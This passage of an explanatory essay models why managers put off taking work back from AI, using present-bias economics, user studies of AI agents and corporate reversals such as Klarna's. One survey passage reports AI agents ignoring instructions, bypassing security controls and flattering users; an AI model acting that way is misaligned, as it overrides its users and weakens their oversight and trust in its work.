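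Leaving the work with the AI may also be hard to reverse. The last person who knows how to put the reports together might resign, and the manager could then lose the chance to do B at all. A risk of about 5.4 per cent of this happening in the coming week is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting for the audit.

A naive manager with β = 0.7 also waits for the audit, because waiting looks worth 188.0 to her and acting now looks worth 165.8. If the news is good, the manager with no present bias does B immediately. The naive manager faces the original option B again and puts it off every week, although she has nothing left to learn. If the news is bad, neither manager acts, so an observer never learns which kind of manager was waiting.

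It can be impossible to tell from a single week's wait whether a manager is procrastinating or waiting sensibly. Suppose the chance that B pays off is 70 per cent instead of 50. For a manager with no present bias, acting now is then worth 371.6 and waiting for the audit is worth 375.9, so the manager waits. A naive manager with β = 0.7 who is certain that B will pay off gets the same figures, because a 70 per cent chance and a weight of 0.7 enter the calculation in the same way.

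### Forgetting, or preferring the AI

The manager may have forgotten B. Ericson's *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (2014) adds memory to O'Donoghue and Rabin's approach. In his model, a person has some chance of forgetting a task in each period, and once she forgets it, she never remembers it again. If the manager had a 95 per cent chance of remembering B each week, she would have only a 7 per cent chance of still remembering it after a year.

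People also overestimate their memories. In an earlier experiment, Ericson found that participants' choices implied at least a 75 per cent chance of remembering to claim a delayed payment, but they claimed it only about half the time.

Procrastination makes forgetting more likely because it leaves more time to forget. A reminder would help, but setting one up takes a little effort now for a later benefit, so a naive person may put that off too. But someone who worries about forgetting has a reason to hurry. If the naive manager thought there was even a 1.2 per cent chance that she would forget B for good by next week, she would do it now. If she knew that her calendar would remind her, she would stop worrying and put B off again. Ericson shows that expected reminders can leave people worse off for this reason, whereas unexpected ones cannot.

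A sales report that arrives every Monday would be hard to forget. A manager is more likely to forget a task the AI does out of sight, such as sorting invoices, though this is an inference.

She may also prefer to leave the work with the AI. If B yielded less than about 0.8 a week, it would not be worth doing even for someone with no present bias. She might still tell her director that she plans to rebuild the team, because she thinks he wants to hear it. A manager with choice overload might also do nothing, but she would struggle to say which option she intended to carry out.

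### Why completion dates aren't enough

Researchers often know only when people completed a task. Brown and Previtero, for instance, classified employees as procrastinators if they chose a health plan on the last day. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked whether such dates can reveal present bias.

In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person can do a task once, on any day up to a deadline. The task is easier on some days than on others, so even someone with no present bias may wait for a better day. They prove that if she hasn't yet done the task, her chance of doing it on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches. This holds whatever her present bias and however much of it she foresees. With fewer days left, she is less likely to get an easier one, so she becomes more willing to do the task on a harder day.

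A rush before the deadline is therefore no sign of present bias. The exact pattern of filing dates doesn't reveal it either, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two employees must each file a form today or tomorrow. The first has no present bias, and each day her effort to file is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Tomorrow's effort will be 4 on average, so she files today if it takes 3. The second has β = ½, and each day her effort is equally likely to be 1 or 7. Tomorrow's average of 4 feels like 2 to her, so she files today if it takes 1. Both employees file today half the time, so someone who sees only the dates can't tell which is biased.

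Heidhues and Strack prove a general version of this for people who are completely naive or completely sophisticated, but not for people who are partially naive. For any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls, and essentially any β and δ, some distribution of costs and benefits produces exactly that pattern.

Their assumptions make the researcher's job easier than it would be in practice. She knows the exact probability that the person will finish on each day. Nobody forgets the task. The costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day, and one day's draw doesn't affect the next. Without these restrictions on costs and benefits, any pattern of completion dates would be compatible with any β.

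Researchers can estimate β from dates if they assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs, but the estimate then depends on that shape. Heidhues and Strack give the example of a person with no present bias, whose true β is 1, and who has five days to complete a task. An analyst who knew the mean and standard deviation of the person's payoffs, but assumed one of four common shapes instead of the true one, would estimate β to be between 0.56 and 0.82.

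Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting from Task-Completion*, considered tasks with several deadlines and a further penalty for missing each one, like parking tickets in New York. People become more likely to pay before each deadline and less likely just after it. This pattern may not be enough to identify present bias, because in the paper's numerical examples, a person with β = 0.8 behaved almost exactly like one with no bias after Heffetz and his colleagues adjusted the costs. They don't give a formal proof.

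Forgetting might be easier to detect. If people forget quickly, their chance of finishing can fall during the long stretches between deadlines, which doesn't happen in the model without forgetting. But it can also fall in a group that mixes prompt and slow people, because the prompt ones finish early and the slow ones remain. Ericson (2017) calculates that researchers who assume perfect memory get biased estimates of present bias, because forgetful people are much less likely to act at the deadline.

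Heidhues and Strack's proof does not strictly cover handback, because they study tasks with a deadline and exclude those that bring a continuing benefit once completed, as taking back a weekly report does. For the excluded tasks, they think a person's wish for an earlier deadline could in theory reveal something about the bias she expects in herself. Still, a director who knows only that the manager hasn't acted for a year has even less information than the researcher in their model.

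### What evidence would help?

The director could learn more by asking the manager what she plans to do and by changing one thing at a time. The table shows, for each explanation, what to expect if it were the only one.

| Why she hasn't acted | What she plans | What she does after good news | What she does after an unexpected reminder | What she would pay to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is waiting for news | To act if the news is good | Acts | Keeps waiting for the news | Something before the news, nothing after it |
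| She is naive and procrastinating | To act next week | Plans to act next week | Plans to act next week | A little, week after week |
| She has forgotten | Nothing, until somebody asks | Acts if the news reminds her | Acts | Nothing, until somebody reminds her |
| She prefers the AI | To leave things as they are | Nothing, unless it changes her mind | Nothing | Little or nothing |

The most useful record would be the manager's written plan, naming one option for taking work back, a date, and anything that would change her mind. If she is waiting for an audit, she can say so, and the director can check what she does when it arrives. If she is waiting for a quiet week, she would probably name that condition instead of a date. A naive procrastinator would name a date and expect to keep to it.

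Missing one date is weak evidence of procrastination. Suppose a manager with no present bias misses a quarter of her dates because of real emergencies. If the emergencies were unrelated, she would miss four dates in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time. Four straight misses with no new information would therefore be fairly strong evidence that a manager was procrastinating, unless one long emergency, such as a merger, explained them all. A manager who eventually keeps to a date may still have been procrastinating, because a person whose present bias varies, as in *Procrastination with variable present bias*, may delay for months and then act.

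Asking for a plan also reminds her of the task. If she had forgotten B and does it soon after the director asks, forgetting is the more likely explanation for the delay. Heffetz and colleagues recommend a similar test using their data on parking tickets, for which the city changed the date it sent reminder letters. A letter should make a difference only to people who have forgotten their ticket. But someone who doesn't do the task after a reminder may still have forgotten it, because in Ericson's model a person can remember a task, put it off and forget it again.

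Deadlines are harder to interpret. In a field experiment, Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017) found that patients with fairly tight deadlines acted earlier and more often than patients with none. They attribute this to limited memory, but a deadline would also make a procrastinator act.

A person who asks for a deadline reveals more. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found that students had a strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. As with the restricted savings accounts in the Philippines, this suggests some self-knowledge. But a manager who hasn't asked for a deadline may be naive, and even a sophisticated person may not want one. According to Heidhues and Strack (2019), an earlier version of their paper, nobody in their model wants an earlier deadline, because tomorrow's costs don't depend on today's. Students who ask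 for one must expect their costs to change over time, or have preferences that the β-δ formula doesn't describe.

The director could also find out how much the manager would pay for flexibility. Before the audit, a manager with no present bias would pay up to 19.6 to decide after seeing the result, rather than commit to doing B next week regardless. After good news she would pay nothing, because she is ready to act. If the director then told a naive manager to do B this week, lose it, or pay to delay it by a week, she would pay up to 4.3 for the delay, and she would pay again the next week. At 4 a week, after ten weeks she would have paid as much as B itself would cost her.

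Someone waiting for a quiet week would also pay for more time. Heidhues and Strack suggest watching how the amount a person would pay changes as a deadline approaches. It should fall quickly if the person values the chance of an easier day, and more slowly if the person is present-biased. This test takes a lot of data. In their five-day example, even a researcher who knew the discount factor δ could only place the present-bias parameter β between 0.82 and 1.28. With 20 days, the researcher could estimate β precisely, but would still need to know δ.

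Heffetz and colleagues propose another test, which compares how people respond to immediate effort and to delayed costs. Reducing the effort B takes should influence the naive manager more than increasing its later benefits by the same amount, while a manager with no present bias should respond almost equally to both changes. The test is hard to apply because other people can't easily see how much effort B would take a manager.

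None of this is much use if the manager doesn't want the work back. To find out, the director could offer to have somebody else carry out B today, with no effort from the manager and no charge to her budget. A procrastinator would accept, and so would someone waiting for the audit, since she would no longer risk wasting an effort of 40. If the manager refused, she would probably rather leave the reports with the AI.

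## Do people and firms take work back from AI?

People often take a single step or task back from an AI system and then continue delegating. There is much less evidence on whether they take back a whole type of work, or whether those who intend to do so put it off. Researchers need to know both what a person planned and what they did to detect procrastination, but most studies of AI users record only one of these.

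### How oversight changes with experience

Approving each draft is one of the least demanding ways for a manager to take work back from AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how this habit changes with experience among users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. By default, users must approve every action, but they can turn this off. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

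Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If so, a person who stops approving each step hasn't given up control. But the data don't show whether people interrupted when it mattered.

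Few of the interruptions look like users taking work back. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 of them by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical details or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, users wanted to take the next step themselves, and in another 7 per cent they had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users took over in roughly one turn in 80. Some users who took over, such as those who wanted to test the code by hand, may have planned from the start to do so.

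A larger problem is that anyone who takes all her programming back stops using Claude Code and drops out of the data, so only people who were reasonably happy with it reach 750 sessions. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always let the agent run and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave, the share who let it run rises from 20 to 40 per cent, although none of the remaining users has changed her habits. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise reflects growing trust, and it may well do, but cautious users leaving could also explain the published averages.

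People may also step in less because the agent has improved. From August to December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A manager whose AI improved that much might reasonably lose interest in taking the reports back.

### After something goes wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found that supervising most of an agent's actions took several times longer than doing the work alone. Someone who believes this and keeps delegating might be procrastinating, but the complaint as reported includes no plan to stop.

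The researchers then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate to AI agents. Each read about five kinds of failure, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or bypassing a security control, and said whether each had happened to them. Those who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the repair by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

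This participant took back one task but kept the general arrangement. The most common longer-term remedy participants described was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of remedies. Others would restrict what the agent could do without asking, or check its work more carefully. But Mittal and colleagues recruited people who delegated often, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on agents for good after a bad experience.

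People also remember these failures poorly. When asked at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants gave a specific example. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. The failures that participants considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. A manager may therefore leave work with the AI because she has forgotten its mistakes or never saw them. In that case she isn't procrastinating, because she hasn't formed an intention to take the work back.

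### When switching back takes almost no effort

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, even a naive person immediately takes work back from AI if doing so is worthwhile and takes almost no effort. In two experiments, people needed little more than a click to switch between doing the work themselves and using an AI.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, asked 73 students to complete 16 tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user, in a program for managing a website. One group worked by hand. A second could also use an AI assistant, and a third had the same choice but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

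Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they delegated, measured by how often they messaged the assistant. The kind of task made no statistically detectable difference. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, although a deletion is harder to undo. Even in the group told to rely on the assistant, some students hardly used it. That group made 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 in the group without an assistant, but didn't finish significantly faster.

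If people at work differ as much as the students did, the average rate at which they take work back from AI won't describe many of them. One manager might delegate almost nothing, and another might never think of taking anything back. We can't learn more than this from the experiment because it lasted a single session, which gave the students no time to regret delegating or to lose skills by it.

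*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) followed 21 chess players over a longer series of decisions. Each played a game with an AI partner. On every move, one of the two chose the type of piece and the other chose where to move it, and the player decided which job to do. Players switched jobs on 405 of 1,167 moves (about 35 per cent).

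Many players felt that choosing the piece gave them more control. One blamed the AI for losing a knight early, then took over choosing the piece to limit the damage it could do. Others handed that choice to the AI when they were short of time or faced too many possibilities. So people can quickly take a decision back, and hand it over again, when switching carries no penalty and they see the AI's mistakes immediately. The manager's position is different because a misleading sales figure may go unnoticed for months.

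Players made weaker moves after they switched jobs. The expected loss from a move, as scored by a chess engine, was about 29 per cent higher than when they kept the same job. Switching may have briefly made them play worse. They may also have switched because they were already confused, though their positions were not measurably more critical beforehand. Players shared the work with the AI in both jobs, so nobody in this study took the whole task back.

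### What people say they want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults on how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. They chose the entire task in 15 per cent of answers and none of it in 16 per cent. For tasks at work, they chose the entire task in only 11 per cent of answers.

Experienced programmers let Claude Code run freely in 40 per cent of sessions, but comparing that with these figures doesn't show that people delegate more than they want to. The figures cover different people doing different tasks, and a programmer who lets an agent run can still review the code afterwards. A researcher looking for a gap between wishes and behaviour would have to ask the same people about both.

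The survey's evidence on how closely people want to supervise AI is also mixed. The paper emphasises that respondents wanted AI to do a lot of the work while they stayed involved. One wanted help with scheduling, for example, but insisted on approving each appointment. Yet only 8.8 per cent of usable written answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve, choose or override. People who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for other differences. This might suggest that most people did not come to regret delegating, but those who liked the idea of AI doing a task may also have been the first to try it.

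### Does an easy way back encourage people to delegate?

People may delegate more readily if they know they can reverse the decision. In experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. But correcting a forecast is a much smaller step than taking back a job, and the participants were using a forecasting formula, not an agent that works unsupervised for half an hour.

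The newer studies of agents don't establish whether being able to take work back changes how much people hand over. Claude Code users can always interrupt it, and both groups with an assistant in the study by Dizon and colleagues could always do the task by hand. A proper test would let some people drop an AI agent at any time, have others commit to it for a month, and compare how much work each group handed over. It would also need to run long enough to see who dropped the agent.

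In the model, the option to take work back can lead a naive manager to delegate work she would otherwise have kept. Suppose her team still writes the sales report. In one very busy week, giving it to the AI would save her 12 units of effort, but she would lose 5 units of benefit in every later week that the AI kept writing it. If she could never take the report back, those later losses would total 171.5 units when discounted to today (with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98, as before), so she would keep it.

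Now suppose she could take the report back for an effort of 11. She expects to do that next week, so she counts that effort and one week's lost benefit. Together they weigh only about 11.0 today, less than the 12 she saves, so she hands the report over. But next week she puts off taking it back, just as she put off option A when fading skills raised its effort to 11. She keeps waiting and loses about 233 in long-run value from a decision she thought would save her a little trouble.

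If taking the report back required an effort of 10 instead, she would still delegate, but she would take it back a week later as planned. An exit harms her only if it is easy enough to count on but takes more effort than she is willing to make on the day. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often real users delegate because they can take the work back and then fail to do so.

### AI as a temptation

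Access to an AI system may also harm people who predict their own behaviour perfectly. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can delegate to an AI agent. The model assumes that self-control is unpleasant, and that resisting an immediate reward is more unpleasant when the reward is larger. It uses this assumption instead of present bias.

The researcher begins with low skill. In each period she can do a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long one, whose payoff comes in the next period and has a discounted value of G, which is greater than 1. While her skill is low, a project succeeds with probability p_N if she does it herself and with a higher probability, p_A, if the AI does it. Once she is skilled she always succeeds, but in the basic model she can become skilled only by working without AI.

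The cost of self-control is α(τ − r)², where τ is the largest immediate payoff she could expect this period, r is the immediate payoff she expects from what she actually does, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation.

Let p_N = 0.5, p_A = 0.8, G = 2 and α = 1.2. Without AI, her most tempting choice is the short project, worth 0.5. The long project yields nothing now, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 1.2 × 0.5² = 0.7, and she chooses it. With AI, she could get an expected 0.8 immediately by giving it the short project. Doing the long project herself is then worth 1 − 1.2 × 0.8² ≈ 0.23, and doing the short project herself is worth 0.5 − 1.2 × 0.3² ≈ 0.39. So if she works alone, she now prefers the short project.

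If the researcher is patient, she still refuses to use the AI because she wants to become skilled, but the temptation makes her switch to the short project. If she is impatient, she has the AI do the long project and never becomes skilled. The table applies Fudenberg and Levine's formulas to these and two other cases, again with p_N = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8. The last two columns show her average discounted value per period.

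| Their name for the effect | G | α | δ | What she does without AI | What she does when AI is available | Value without AI | Value with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Long project herself; becomes skilled | Long project with AI; stays unskilled | 0.850 | 0.832 |
| Discouragement | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Long project herself; becomes skilled | Short project with AI; stays unskilled | 0.825 | 0.800 |
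| Reversal | 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Long project herself; becomes skilled | Short project herself; becomes skilled | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 3.6 | 0.95 | Long project herself; stays unskilled | Short project herself; becomes skilled | 1.100 | 0.959 |

In all four cases, she is worse off when AI is available, including the two where she never uses it. If resisting temptation took no effort (α = 0), access to AI could never make her worse off, because she would use it only when it helped.

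In the last case, the researcher without AI avoids becoming skilled because a skilled person could earn an immediate payoff of 1 at any time and would find that harder to resist. With AI, she faces temptation while unskilled too, so she no longer has much reason to stay unskilled. She learns more than she would without AI, but she is worse off.

The reversal depends on squaring the gap. In the example, AI raises the most tempting payoff by 0.3. If the cost of self-control were proportional to the gap, both projects she could do herself would lose the same amount and she would rank them as before. With a squared gap, the long project loses more because its gap was already larger. Fudenberg and Levine state that the result relies on this assumption.

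The paper is about a different problem from the manager's delay, because the researcher can stop using AI in any period without rebuilding anything, and she never wrongly expects to do better next week. But it suggests a difficulty that O'Donoghue and Rabin's model leaves out. If the AI is still available after the manager's team starts writing the sales report again, they may have to resist using it every Monday, so taking the work back would require continuing effort as well as the effort of starting.

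The basic model also assumes that AI does better than beginners and worse than experts. If AI outperforms experts too, becoming skilled is worth less, so there is less reason to do the work by hand. In a more general version, skills can fade, and even a patient researcher may keep using AI because she would otherwise have to relearn them so often.

Some evidence supports the model's assumption that people learn less when AI does the work. Fudenberg and Levine cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance reduced software engineers' understanding without saving them significant time, and those who delegated everything lost the most. The experiment didn't measure how unpleasant people find it to resist using AI.

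### Companies that reversed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was one of two companies that attracted attention in 2025 for changing their minds about AI in customer service. Early in 2024, it had said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. About 15 months later, in May 2025, its chief executive said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna took back part of the work by recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it kept the assistant.

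In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff union challenged the decision and said that the number of calls was rising. Within about a month, in August, the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

The bank had an easier task than the manager in the example. Most of the people who knew the work were still there, so it had little to rebuild, and the union gave it a reason to decide quickly. Klarna's 15 months may include some procrastination, but the company also needed time to discover that quality had fallen. As with employees who file a form late, the dates alone don't show how much of the delay was procrastination.

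Such cases also can't show how common delay is, because companies make the news when they rehire people but usually not while they are putting it off. A survey could help by asking firms which tasks they plan to take back and by when, then asking a year later whether they have done so.

### Does a model of one person fit a firm?

O'Donoghue and Rabin's model describes one person who bears the burden, receives the benefits and makes the same decision every week. In a firm, different people may do each of these. Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern (2020), in *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion*, treat companies as present-biased because shareholders often prefer immediate profit. Shareholders may be short-sighted without procrastinating, though. If they consistently care little about later benefits, they won't want the work back next week either. Procrastination in the strict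 sense requires someone who keeps wrongly expecting to act, and in a firm that is more likely to be a manager who dreads the interviewing.

Managers also change jobs, and a new manager may have less present bias or more energy. If one manager in three has little enough present bias to carry out option B, and each stays for two years, a firm that starts with a randomly chosen manager will wait four years on average for one who does it. By then, a new manager may never have seen the team write a report and may regard the AI's work as normal, so a delay that began as procrastination could continue because nobody wants the work back.

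Large decisions often need more than one person's approval, which can lengthen the delay. Suppose two executives must both be ready to act in the same week, and each is ready in one week out of ten. If their ready weeks are independent, they will take 100 weeks on average to agree, compared with ten weeks for either alone. On the other hand, a firm's director can order a manager to act, while few people have anyone with that authority over their personal decisions.

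Rivals might also make a firm act sooner. Saraf and colleagues model two naive people who race to finish the same task. The first to finish wins a prize, and they split it if they tie.

In one of their examples, the effort a task requires grows each time a person puts it off. Suppose the effort is 10 this week and rises by 40 per cent a week, and that β = 0.7 with no ordinary discounting. An effort of 10 today feels as large as an effort of about 14.3 next week, but waiting a week raises it only to 14. A naive person therefore waits, and keeps waiting each week until she has no time left. If she can put the task off ten times, it eventually takes an effort of 289.

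A prize of about 0.6 can be enough to prevent this. If she expects her rival to finish today, she will lose her half of the prize by waiting, and that half is just large enough to outweigh the apparent saving from delay. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both to finish immediately, meaning that neither expects to do better by changing her plan alone.

But there is a second equilibrium in which both wait until the last moment. If her rival will delay, she can put the task off another week and still expect to win. In this example, the bad outcome remains possible for any prize up to about 11.8, which is more than the task's original effort. Saraf and colleagues prove this too, though they emphasise the good outcome. A small amount of competition helps only if each side expects the other to act promptly.

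Their more general result covers tasks for which the least costly way of finishing is also the quickest. Taking work back from AI may not be such a task, because retraining a team over several months may be better than quickly hiring new staff. A prize for speed could then push a firm towards the worse method.

The race also has to reward firms for taking work back, but a firm that takes its reports back before its competitors do usually gains nothing by being first. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, firms are racing to delegate instead, and a prize for finishing first would speed up delegation. Competition could even reduce the benefit of option B so much that the firm would be right to leave the work with the AI.

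Customer service may be an exception. If customers dislike talking to machines, the first bank to promise that a person will answer the phone could win business from its rivals. The rivals would then have a reason to hurry, provided they expected to lose customers before they could do the same.

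## Which ways of offering handback reduce delay?

A director who suspects the manager is procrastinating can change when the manager may take the work back, what happens if she does nothing, or which options she has. The evidence on these changes comes mostly from retirement plans, surveys and vouchers. Everything below about the manager and her AI system is therefore an inference that uses the menu model and the same invented numbers (β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98 a week).

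### Fewer dates

The naive manager puts off option B because a delay of one week looks slightly better than acting now. A delay of two weeks looks worse than acting now (368.4 against 371.6), so if the director lets her start B only every second week, she starts on the first date he offers. Fortnightly dates would also work if she could otherwise decide every day, because she would then tolerate a delay of ten days.

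How far apart the dates need to be depends on her present bias. The table shows roughly the lowest β at which a completely naive manager would do B on the first date. It also shows what a manager with no present bias would lose if she became ready a week after one date and had to wait for the next.

| Gap between dates | Lowest β at which the naive manager acts | Long-run value lost by just missing a date |
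|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.79 | 0 |
| 2 weeks | 0.65 | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 0.48 | 32 |
| 13 weeks | 0.24 | 118 |

Longer gaps also help when a date falls in a week when the work is harder than usual. Suppose the interviewing would take an effort of 44 this week instead of 40, which lowers the value of B to 367.6. With fortnightly dates, that is slightly less than she expects from the next date, so she waits. With dates four weeks apart, waiting is worth only 353.8, so she acts unless the effort rises above about 58.

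The drawback is that the director can't respond quickly if the AI starts making serious mistakes between dates. She can reduce this risk by keeping an emergency stop available at all times. Switching the AI off doesn't rebuild the team, so she would still have to wait until the next date for B. But if someone else can comfortably cover the AI's work in the meantime, the stop becomes a temporary handback and may give her a reason to delay.

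The dates must also be firm, because if she thinks the director would make an exception for her next week, she is back to deciding every week.

### Required choices

An active decision is a procedure that requires an explicit choice by a given date, with no default. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied one at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. There was no real penalty for ignoring the form, but only 5 per cent did. It came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and the personnel department reminded people who didn't return it.

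The company then switched to a telephone system, and new employees joined the savings plan only if they phoned. It made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect saving. Carroll and colleagues compared people hired from January to July 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998. After three months in the job, 69 per cent of the 1997 group had joined, against 41 per cent of the 1998 group. The gap of 28 percentage points narrowed to 17 after two years and 5 after three and a half.

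The form mainly affected people who would otherwise have joined late. It made almost no difference to the keenest savers, who joined immediately under either system. The 30-day limit also did not seem to make people choose carelessly, since their savings rates varied no more unpredictably than those of people who had taken their time.

The two groups were similar in age, sex and pay. The company also made its plan more attractive when it dropped the form, for example by allowing loans, so the comparison may understate the effect. But the form wasn't the only difference, because under the old system anyone who didn't join in the first 30 days expected to wait until the following January.

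Carroll and colleagues argue that this limit can't explain the result. If it had only hurried people who would have joined by January anyway, the two groups would have been level after a year. But the 1998 group took 30 months to reach the level the 1997 group had reached in three months. In the menu model, though, limited dates can also move people who would otherwise delay for years, so the dates' effect could last well beyond January. The study can't fully separate the effect of the required choice from that of the long wait for another chance.

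For work delegated to AI, the equivalent would be a dated review at which somebody must renew the delegation or end it. Judging by the manager's numbers, the decision would have to bind her for a while to prevent delay. If she can renew today and still start B next week, she renews, expecting to cancel in a few days. If renewing keeps the reports with the AI for 13 weeks, waiting until the next review to do B is worth only 295 to her today, so she does B now.

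A firm would also need managers to attend the review. The financial company sent its form with paperwork people had to complete anyway, and a director could similarly attach the review to the annual budget.

### When a required choice does harm

Some people have a good reason to wait, such as a busy month. Choi and colleagues include this in their model of employees who put off changing their savings rate. An employee loses a fixed amount each pay period until she makes the change. Changing takes 1 unit of effort in a busy period and none in a free one. Nine in ten periods are busy. She is completely naive, with β = ⅔. The table shows the results of their formulas for three sizes of loss.

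| Loss per pay period | What she does if she can wait | Expected total loss if she can wait | Expected total loss if she must choose now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Waits for a free period | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Waits for a free period | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | Acts at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the loss is 0.05, she is right to wait, and requiring her to choose doubles her expected loss. When the loss is 0.5, she still waits, though acting would be much better for her, and requiring her to choose leaves her 3.6 better off.

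In the last row, raising her loss per period from 0.5 to 0.6 also makes her act, which reduces her total loss from 4.5 to 0.9. Choi and colleagues conclude that people are sometimes better off with a bad default than with a mediocre one. They calculated the best default savings rate for four companies. It was near the average of what employees wanted at two, but 0 per cent at another and 15 per cent at the fourth.

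The director could apply the same idea by charging the manager 6.4 a week, in the example's units, for as long as the AI writes the reports. If doing B ended the charge, she would do it at once. But he would also be charging managers who are right to keep the AI.

Carroll and colleagues find that required choices work best when people have strong present bias and their needs differ widely. A good default saves people the effort of choosing if nearly everyone needs the same thing, and a default may also protect them from mistakes if they know too little to choose well. In a rough calibration of the model, required choices work best when β is below 0.6 for sophisticated employees or below 0.9 for naive ones, though Carroll and colleagues call these figures only suggestive.

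A firm could use the same test. If AI does some departments' work better than others', the firm has a reason to ask each manager. If AI does one kind of report badly in every department, the firm could return that report to people.

### Delegation that expires

Automatic enrolment changes what happens to people who do nothing. At three firms that Choi and colleagues describe, more than 85 per cent of staff took part under automatic enrolment, however long they had worked there. When staff had to sign up themselves, fewer than half had joined after six months.

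People also tend to accept the details of a default. Carroll and colleagues, citing Brigitte Madrian, Dennis Shea and others, report that about three-quarters of participants in firms with automatic enrolment kept both the default savings rate and the default investments. A typical default was 3 per cent of pay, even though employers often matched contributions up to 6 per cent. So a default can get people to start saving but leave many of them saving too little.

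The equivalent for AI would be delegation that expires on a set date unless somebody renews it. The comparison is imperfect because automatic enrolment does the employee's paperwork, whereas somebody would still have to interview analysts after the delegation expired. An expiry date would suit option A better. If everyone knows that the sales report returns to the team on 1 March, and the director has already decided who will write it, the manager doesn't have to start anything.

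The risk with option B is that the manager renews out of habit. The naive manager will put off B for another week if doing so takes an effort of no more than about 4.3. If renewing takes only a signature, she renews each time and the expiry date has no effect. If renewing requires reviewing the AI's recent errors, at an effort of 5, she does B instead, as long as the reports can't go unwritten.

Renewal can also be too hard. Suppose that in another department the AI's report is better than the team's by 5 a week. If the agreement expires and renewing it takes an effort of more than about 10.9, a naive manager puts off the renewal forever, and her team keeps writing the worse report. An effort between 4.3 and 10.9 would avoid both problems in these two examples, but a director could hardly measure effort that precisely.

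A longer renewal form may not help if people learn to fill it in without thinking, as overseers may do when they get too many requests for approval. People seem more likely to give renewals their attention if there are fewer of them and each includes a few questions about actual mistakes.

### One easy option first

In the retirement example, a naive employee with 30 varied funds never joined her plan because she always meant to compare the funds first. Suppose she can join by ticking a box that puts her savings in the index fund, and still compare the funds later. Ticking the box takes an effort of 0.5, and one week of the index fund's benefit is worth 0.69 to her today, so she ticks it, although she expects to replace the fund next week. She never compares the funds, but she gets a benefit of 1 a week out of a possible 1.2.

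James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied a scheme of this kind called Quick Enrollment, which let employees join by accepting a savings rate and an investment mix their employer had already selected. At one company, it roughly tripled participation among new employees three months after they were hired. The scheme both made joining easier and removed the need to compare options, so its success doesn't show whether employees had been procrastinating or were overwhelmed by the choice.

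A tiered menu is a milder version that shows a few ready-made mixtures of funds first, with the full list available to anyone who wants it. This should help people with choice overload. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues suggest that the more people think a choice needs expert knowledge, the more inclined they are to avoid making it or to leave it to someone they consider an expert.

The order of the menu shouldn't matter to the naive manager. If the director lists option A first, the manager still knows about B and plans to do it next week. Reducing the effort of A to below 3.43 would help, because she would then do it as a temporary step. The director might achieve this by writing the handover notes and choosing who takes over the report, so that the manager only has to agree. As with the colleague from finance, the risk is that a comfortable temporary handback prevents a full one.

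### Deadlines

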